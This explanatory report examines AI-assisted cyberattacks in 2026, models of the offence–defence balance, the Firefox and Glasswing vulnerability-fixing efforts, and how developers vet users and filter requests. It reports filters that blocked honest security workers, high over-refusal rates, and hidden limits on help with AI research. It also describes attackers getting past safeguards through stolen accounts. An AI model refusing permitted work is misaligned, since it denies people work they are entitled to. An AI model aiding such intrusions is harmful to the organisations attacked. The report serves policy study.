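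Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets were consistent with state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly connected with Ukraine and military drones. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, along with commercial registry data on more than half a million companies. The group used Claude at every stage, and its members mostly adjusted the instructions that the AI agents followed.

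AI may help experts do more difficult work as well as attack more targets. The group that included the two undergraduates used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though some may have been harmless or duplicates. The group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A few years ago, a government would have needed a standing team of specialists for such work.

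On present evidence, AI has helped people with some skill more visibly than it has helped complete beginners. This may be partly because successful espionage groups attract investigation, while a teenager who uses an AI agent to break into a local shop's computers may never appear in a report.

### More AI attacks, or more attacks?

Attackers who adopt AI can raise the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm while lowering the success rate. Four of the campaigns have figures for the number of targets and the number of known break-ins.

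| Reported by | Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One activist | 42 | At least 14 | 33% |
| Anthropic | Group including two students | About 50 | At least 3 | 6% |
| Unit 42 | Unnamed operators | At least 19 | 10 | 53% |
| CrowdStrike | Vapor Panda | Over 200 | 9 | Under 5% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attackers, because investigators may count an organisation as a target after a brief scan or only after a serious attempt, and they may discover more break-ins later. Unit 42 also could not link every operation to a particular target. But a low success rate is little comfort. Vapor Panda still achieved nine break-ins in 11 days, about one every 29 hours, and breaking into a foreign ministry may matter more to a spy than 100 failures elsewhere.

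Attacks that use AI have almost certainly become more common. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents within three weeks. Skinner reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) also says automated attacks are becoming more frequent, but gives no count. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of a presidential order.

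An increase in attacks that use AI does not prove that attacks overall have increased. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks but that its effect on their frequency was unknown. The autumn campaigns are further evidence of greater speed and scale, but they don't show whether attacks have become more frequent. EconoTimes reports that Google and Mandiant compared the new frameworks with older security-testing tools that attackers had also repurposed. If a criminal replaces an old tool with a new one, the number of AI attacks rises but the total number of attacks stays the same.

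Better detection can raise the count too. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, meaning that it sets off many alarms, and has published signs that help organisations recognise an attack. More organisations will now find these attacks in their records, including some from months ago. Investigators also recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's instructions to its agents, which are unusually good evidence that AI was involved. In an ordinary break-in, investigators may never learn whether the attacker used a chatbot to write the code.

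Other attacks are missing from the count. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record with an AI company. The activist in Anthropic's case worked for a month through stolen access to Claude, so the activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Quiet attackers are less likely to be noticed than noisy ones, so the known cases may make AI attacks look clumsier than they are.

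Counting installations of the tools doesn't show how much damage they do. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to the FBI. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys thought ARTEX's use might extend far beyond the known campaigns. A later count, covering 1 June to 24 November, found 8,427 panels, of which 7,596 appeared only after the developer had withdrawn the tool (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). Some of the panels belonged to researchers and authorised security testers, and any one panel might have run hundreds of attacks or none.

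Many of the people reporting these attacks have something to sell. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz, where McCarthy and Ramati work, all sell products against the threats they describe. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest too, although its report also embarrasses the company by showing how much attackers did with Claude. These commercial interests are more reason to doubt phrases such as "explosive growth" than specific numbers of victims. Government warnings and reports from several competing firms agree on the main facts, so the whole trend is very unlikely to be marketing.

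The most worrying sign of a general increase comes from incident responders, the specialists organisations call after a break-in. EconoTimes reports that executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and the consultancy Kroll told NBC News in November that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away. Mandiant's chief technology officer said demand had accelerated over the previous two months, which coincides with the spread of the new frameworks. The insurance broker Marsh said incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders. These accounts make a rise in serious incidents likely, but they include no figure for how many organisations were refused and do not show that AI caused the extra work.

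The timing of a disruption can mislead people about its cause. Widespread technology failures disrupted American services and federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's December warning, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults rather than attacks, according to Skinner. It is equally hard to tell whether AI explains attackers' speed. CrowdStrike (2026) found that, for flaws with public working exploit code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the code's release. Attackers don't need AI to copy a published exploit, so that figure alone isn't evidence that AI made them faster.

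### What would show a rise in damage?

The known cases already include real harm. For example, attackers took the information of 67,000 South Koreans, and the activist exposed people's political views. To show that AI has increased total damage, researchers would need to know how much harm would have happened without it.

Insurance claims would be a good place to start, because insurers record what an attack cost as well as whether it happened. For example, an insurer with 10,000 business customers might receive 100 claims for cyberattacks one year and 130 the next, with investigators finding signs of AI in 60 of the 130. If nothing else changed, AI caused only 30 additional attacks, because the total rose by 30. The other 30 attacks with signs of AI replaced attacks that would have happened anyway.

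Total losses could even fall while attacks increase. If attackers turned to smaller businesses and the average claim fell from $100,000 to $60,000, total losses would fall from $10 million to $7.8 million. The insurer would also have to allow for changes in what its policies cover and which businesses buy them. Its figures would not include the theft of government secrets.

Mandatory reports to governments could fill some of the gaps, provided the rules on what to report stayed the same from year to year. Investigators could then examine a random sample of incidents for signs of AI, so that easily detected or famous attacks did not dominate the results. For each incident, the useful facts would be the time from the break-in to the theft, the number of people affected, the days of lost service and the cost of recovery.

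Researchers could also compare attacks on small organisations, such as village dentists, with attacks on large banks. If small organisations were once protected because criminals lacked the labour to attack them, and AI now supplies that labour, attacks on them should rise faster than attacks on banks, which were always worth a criminal's time. A similar rise in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a flaw in software that both use or a change in reporting. Insurers could make this comparison with their existing claims if they accounted for how many small businesses had bought cover.

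## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Insurance claims record only successful attacks, so they omit those that failed because someone had already used AI to find and fix the flaw. Software makers can use the same models as attackers, and in 2026 some fixed flaws at record rates. The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The argument that wider access makes people less safe depends on this balance, because its fifth premise is that defences do not keep pace with attacks.

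### What happens when both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in ground invasions and in the search for zero-days. In both models, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because partial defences leave gaps. For example, an invader can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling the wall's length makes it far more than twice as useful.

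In the software model, a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders find *D* and fix them. A flaw that both sides find is no use to the attackers, so they can expect to have:

*attackers' zero-days = A × (1 − D ÷ N)*

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. If each side finds 10, the defenders will on average have found one of the attackers' 10, which leaves the attackers with nine zero-days (flaws the defenders don't know about). If each finds 50, the attackers have 25. If each finds 90, they have nine again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. Better search tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and hurt them after that.

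Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula implies, because they fix more of what the attackers would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. New flaws have the opposite effect, since defenders who find 90 flaws a year fall behind if their colleagues write 100 new ones. They called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but thought the long run would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

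The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defenders have found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. A simple extension allows for this, where *p* is the share of the defenders' discoveries for which users install a fix in time:

*flaws attackers can use = A × (1 − p × D ÷ N)*

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if all fixes arrive in time | Usable if half do | Usable if a tenth do |
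|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If fewer than half of the fixes arrive in time, attackers gain from every improvement in tools for finding flaws, even when defenders have equally good tools. If the number of flaws is finite, defenders have the advantage in the long run only if the fixes reach users.

### Flaws in Firefox

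A contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided early evidence that AI could both find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the competing AI systems together found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. Researchers can't calculate such percentages for ordinary software because they don't know how many flaws it contains.

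In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits, and the model succeeded with only two, in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage, but correctly expected that it would not last long. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, exploited eight of 18 Firefox flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had produced 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown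 Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, including those 271. Outsiders had reported 41 of the others, and Mozilla had found the remaining 111 itself, about two-thirds of them with AI. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 bugs a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March, so April brought roughly as many fixes as the previous 14 months combined.

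Not all of these 180 high-severity flaws would let an attacker take over a computer. An attacker usually has to combine flaws to get past the browser's other protections, and Mozilla gives a flaw this rating without checking whether anyone could exploit it. Braun and Kerschbaumer add that counts of published vulnerabilities are an unreliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to publish the ones they find themselves.

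The failed searches are also good evidence of progress. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to block a whole family of attacks at once instead of one by one. Its logs show that the AI models tried these attacks many times and that the new design stopped them.

All this repair work takes a lot of people. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that more than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort, and that by November security fixes took up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. That figure leaves out the cost of the AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI gave Mozilla free use of their models. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws discovered by AI could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

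It is unclear whether Firefox is running out of flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 that nobody had reported, so either Mythos Preview had missed them or programmers had added them since. Although 81 is fewer than 271, the two models may have searched for different lengths of time. Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake have a method that would help:

*total flaws ≈ first team's finds × second team's finds ÷ finds on both lists*

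If two teams independently search the same version of a program and find 200 and 80 flaws, with 40 on both lists, the program probably has about 400 flaws. If only eight are on both lists, it probably has about 2,000. Teams using similar models would find more of the same flaws than chance predicts, which would make the estimate too low. The published Firefox figures can't be used this way because OpenAI's count of 81 excludes flaws that were already known.

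### From a discovery to an installed fix

Other defenders got early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. The only public figures are for the open-source programs that Anthropic scans itself, on a dashboard it last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

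| Progress by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Many reports were probably only weeks old, since Anthropic's public list grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries between early September and November. Anthropic acknowledges that even a released fix may not be widely installed.

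The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. KIberblick explains that VulnCheck counted only the 217 findings marked "fixed" on the list, whereas Anthropic's count of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. Anthropic's count was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so by that measure maintainers released 208 more fixes in the two months. Even so, Claude produced 57 new candidate findings for each additional fix.

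VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But the figure would also be low if the programme had succeeded and maintainers had fixed the flaws before criminals learned of them. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how people interpret these numbers.

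Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers can fix theirs. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower process for reporting flaws.

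### How the two sides' work differs

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Perhaps the most familiar is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect everything all the time. This fits a hospital with 1,000 computers, where one unpatched machine may be enough to let an intruder in.

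It is less accurate for a program with several layers of protection. If an attack needs three particular flaws and defenders have a 50% chance of having fixed each one, the attack has only a one-in-eight chance of working. An attacker can improve those odds by finding replacements for the fixed flaws, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's tests of Firefox.

Software makers have the source code even when attackers don't, and they can search it for flaws before they release the program. Mozilla, for example, plans to have AI check each change as programmers submit it. Catching flaws this early could be the defenders' greatest advantage, because a flaw they remove before release never needs a patch that users might be slow to install.

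Defenders have the harder job when software is already in use. An attacker can tolerate an exploit that often crashes, but a browser maker can't send 200 million people an update that often crashes. Anthropic has built tools that test whether an AI-written fix removes the flaw and whether the program still works, but it advises maintainers to review such fixes as carefully as any other outside contribution.

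Volunteer maintainers also have to decide which reports deserve a fix. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, he said that hours of checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos had left only one vulnerability, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, curl later published 34 reports from Anthropic. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives too many to handle privately.

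The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings confirm 94.2% of them. This rate is compatible with curl's experience because it covers only reviewed findings and counts real bugs as valid even if someone has already reported them or the maintainer sees no need to fix them. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and maintainers had assessed as critical or high-severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

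AI bug reports have generally improved a great deal. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But better reports can still overwhelm a volunteer maintainer. If 20 accurate reports arrive in a week and each takes an hour to check, a volunteer with five free hours will leave 15 unchecked. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

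In response, Anthropic let projects choose whether to wait for a human review. Those that sign up for its *OSS Scanner* get reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Attackers have no comparable backlog because they can ignore any flaw that looks unpromising, while a maintainer who ignores a report may leave users in danger.

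### Are defenders winning yet?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla bases this on its work with Mythos Preview, which could find every kind of flaw that human experts could. If machines can find these flaws cheaply, attackers should lose the advantage they used to gain from months of human searching.

Mozilla also saw only flaws that an elite human researcher could have found. It takes this as a sign that AI will not keep revealing new kinds of flaws, because people designed Firefox to be understandable to humans. It acknowledges in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complex for people to follow, with new flaws appearing faster than anyone can find them. In that case, defenders would not meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for winning in the long run.

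In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) accepts that defenders may eventually remove most flaws but thinks attackers have the advantage for now. He reasons that attackers have similar tools and will probably find many of the same flaws before users can install a fix. He considers Firefox a poor counterexample because Mozilla had early access to Mythos.

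The first formula shows how much early access could matter. If defenders can find 80 of a program's 100 flaws and attackers, using older tools, can find only 10, the attackers have two zero-days on average. Once the attackers get the same tools, they have 16. If users also install only half of the fixes in time, the attackers can use 48 flaws.

Rescorla's argument depends on both sides finding the same flaws. In 2005 he argued instead that attackers seldom rediscovered the flaws defenders found, so searching for them did little to protect users. Recent evidence fits his newer view better. Anthropic's list contained two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November, and maintainers had fixed at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. This overlap makes a long queue of unfixed reports more dangerous, but it also makes each quick fix more valuable, because an attacker is more likely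 to have been relying on that flaw.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar conclusion to Rescorla's in June. Their report, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), argues that AI can easily shorten attackers' tasks, such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Defenders' tasks are harder to speed up, because they include checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining software across a large organisation. In the longer term, continuous monitoring of their own systems might give defenders an advantage that attackers would struggle to copy.

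This is expert judgment, not a measurement. It draws on the knowledge of the consultation's three authors and advice from outside specialists. The consultation points out that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs attackers' or defenders' tasks. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that Paul England, one of the three, called the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic".

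Mozilla, Rescorla and the National Academies all think defenders could eventually come out ahead, and disagree mainly about how soon. The evidence since July supports the less optimistic view. The six successful attacks on Firefox by Ament and colleagues came five months or more after Mozilla's record month of repairs, and they relied on fixes that Mozilla had written but users had not yet received. These attacks are evidence against the claim that Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, made in November that AI was advancing at just the right pace for engineers to fix flaws before criminals could use them.

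## Can developers give access to some users and not others?

A developer can give some users access to a model and not others as long as the weights stay on computers it controls. Mozilla's engineers, for example, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with the help of a model that Anthropic withheld from almost everyone else. The difficulty is deciding whom to trust, because a professional security tester and a criminal often ask a model for the same thing.

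### From an identity check to a ban

The most thorough check happens before the user types anything. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Anthropic needs this information because a request alone doesn't show who is asking or whether that person has permission.

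People who haven't been through these checks can still use the public model, but filters examine their requests. Anthropic calls the filters classifiers. They are separate AI systems that sort security requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, helps attackers far more than defenders. The filters should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes exploit development and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic blocks this on the public model until it can limit it to people it knows to be trustworthy.
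- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools could already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and investigating a break-in. Any blocks here are probably mistakes.

Many of the mistakes are deliberate, in that Anthropic sets the filters to catch requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". With a wider margin, the filters miss fewer dangerous requests but block more honest users. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

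Even an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users a day, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 4% of honest users will flag 99 attackers and about 40,000 honest users. If the developer banned everyone the filter flagged, it would lose about 400 honest users for each attacker it banned.

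Anthropic therefore responds to most flags more gently. When the filters flagged a security request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. In early data from June, Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. That overall figure is a poor guide to how often security professionals lost access to Fable 5. If 2% of all sessions were security work and the filters flagged half of those, security workers would lose the better model in half their sessions, but those switches would affect only 1% of all sessions.

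Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so Anthropic also stores all traffic on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default. It logs each time an employee reads this traffic and promises not to train new models on it. Storage is a problem for customers who have promised confidentiality to their own clients. Anthropic plans to let them keep the records on their own systems while its automated monitoring continues, and some customers are exempt until then.

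If the records suggest a violation, Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. A blocked request does not by itself count as a violation. Anthropic accepts that no set of safeguards is perfect. People have sometimes bypassed them or used stolen accounts.

### One model under two names

At first Anthropic chose the users itself. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use. Choosing large software makers made sense because a single fix from Microsoft or Apple can protect more people than thousands of companies could on their own.

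On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It wrote that day that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and described its new filters as strong enough. Precision probably explains the apparent contradiction. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and it launched Fable 5 with filters that it admitted were stricter than ideal.

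Glasswing members received the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, without the security filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company kept this difference in access for version 5.1 in September, and it did the same for 5.2 in November.

The split nearly failed in June, when a US government directive barred foreign nationals from both models. A developer can separate users only by facts it has already verified. Anthropic had never before needed to know its customers' nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time, so it cut off everyone.

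In October Anthropic largely replaced invitations with applications. Its verification programme had previously covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. An open-source maintainer with an ordinary paid account can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. In April only about 50 organisations could use a model like Mythos.

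### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. That tier originally gave them GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the outer filters. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

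OpenAI needed a separate model because removing a filter doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. In an internal test of advanced requests, most of which would help an attacker as much as a defender, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had drawn complaints from approved researchers. The test covers only the riskiest work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defence.

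| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals can't share access |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Tests of those systems and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users |
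| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on several general-purpose models | Usually normal safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

By the end of November, Blue no longer unlocked OpenAI's best models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards unless the customer has Red. Even for approved customers, the looser settings are off until an administrator turns them on, which keeps them from employees who don't need them.

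Both companies keep some limits. In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and attacks that overload a service, along with any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the customer neither owns nor has permission to test, and some of its filters stay on even in Red.

Permission is the hardest of these conditions to enforce. Anthropic asks a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It can examine the team's certificates and past work, but it can't contact the owner of every computer the team attacks. Vetting gives good evidence of who a user is but weaker evidence of what they are doing at any given time, so companies that vet users still need to keep records.

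### Honest users who meet a refusal

Defenders complained about refusals throughout the year. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, says Claude blocked his work and directed him to the verification programme, which approved him a few days later. That delay is a minor nuisance for a researcher but could be serious for a company responding to a break-in.

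Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It had also angered AI researchers by limiting the model's help with building advanced AI and not telling them. After they objected, the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hidden limits do particular damage because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard limited the answer, and so doesn't know to apply for an exemption.

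Anthropic defends broad filters by arguing that the alternative was a later release. It made this argument about biology, where Fable 5 at first passed most requests to the weaker model. Starting with a very broad filter let the public use Fable 5 for everything else while researchers worked on a narrower one. Within limits, the argument is sound, because a user blocked in June was no worse off than if Anthropic had never released Fable 5, and everyone else was better off.

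But it has weakened over time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says flagged security requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most of its applications, even though Fable has had two upgrades since June, so the gap between what ordinary users get and what a blocked security worker gets has probably grown.

### Small firms and foreign defenders

Large companies find vetting easiest, because they already have the paperwork. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A testing firm can prove its competence with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without either must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, among other conditions. Testers who work alone can't apply for this tier, however skilled they are. Applicants may wait longer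 than the two-week target because demand is high.

These rules exclude some excellent people, but loosening them would make it easier for a criminal to pose as a testing firm. It would help more to find evidence that a skilled newcomer can produce but an impostor can't. Public credit for discovering a flaw is a good example, and Anthropic could extend it to individuals.

A village dentist with no security staff would gain little from an approved account. Both companies propose to reach people like her through products and services. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a person give the model instructions directly. A customer who receives only a finished patch or a security alert can't steer the model towards an attack. For this reason, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security,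 its code-scanning tool.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the same approach with consultancies and security firms such as IBM, Accenture and Cisco. Each firm keeps control of the model, does the work for its customer and reviews the results. This is a sensible way to reach organisations that would never apply for access. It is less useful to defenders with questions the product's designers did not foresee, and it adds the cost of the consultancy.

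Both companies also offer subsidies. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and wants defenders to use it within six months. Subsidies cover the cost of the model, but volunteers still have no more time to review what it finds.

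Foreign defenders have had access from fairly early on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. But their access was less reliable than that of American companies. After the June suspension, foreign partners had to wait longer than a set of US organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic also reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government. A European company that tests power grids therefore depends on a foreign company and, to some extent, a foreign government for its best tools.

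### Who should decide?

Vetting users gives a developer influence over its customers' competitors as well as over criminals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the launch partners. A rival without access could have lost customers even if its staff were just as good.

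Axios also observed that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider dangerous. Prices only weakly support the suspicion that they profit from scarcity. Anthropic first priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40, the same as for the public Fable 5.2. The commercial advantage more likely comes from the close relationships a company forms with governments and large customers when it decides who gets access.

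OpenAI answers the fairness objection by saying that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (quoted in CyberScoop). Its rules don't entirely match this principle. Besides identity and intended use, OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which means judging centrally whose defence matters most, though some such judgment may be unavoidable while reviewers are scarce.

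Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for projects like Glasswing. Under its October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic will judge the new application too. But the published criteria improve on private invitations, because applicants can at least see what evidence they lack.

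An outside body could hear appeals and make sure that a developer doesn't favour its business partners. It would need to decide quickly, since a fair ruling after six months might come too late to help.

### Making use of the head start

Vetted access is most valuable while no open-weight model can do the same work. Anthropic describes Glasswing as having given defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. How much of that window a defender can use depends on when the developer lets it in:

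*head start = capability lag − time spent waiting for access*

Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models at writing exploits lasted 143 days, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic gave different groups of defenders access at very different points in that period.

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model from | Head start over GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members | 7 April, or earlier for some | At least 143 days |
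| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 87 days |
| Business customers, through Claude Security | 21 August | 7 days |
| Applicants to the expanded programme | 6 October | None (39 days late) |

The last two groups were not as badly off as they appear in the table, because they received newer models than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was also still behind at carrying out long attacks. But most of the individuals and smaller organisations that now qualify could not use a Mythos model during the months when Mythos Preview had no downloadable rival.

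Defenders will probably do better when the next models are released. Anthropic says that each tier will include new models as they appear, so a defender it has already approved could start work close to the day of release and use nearly the whole lag. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which takes up some of that time but allows a closer check on who gets its most capable security model.

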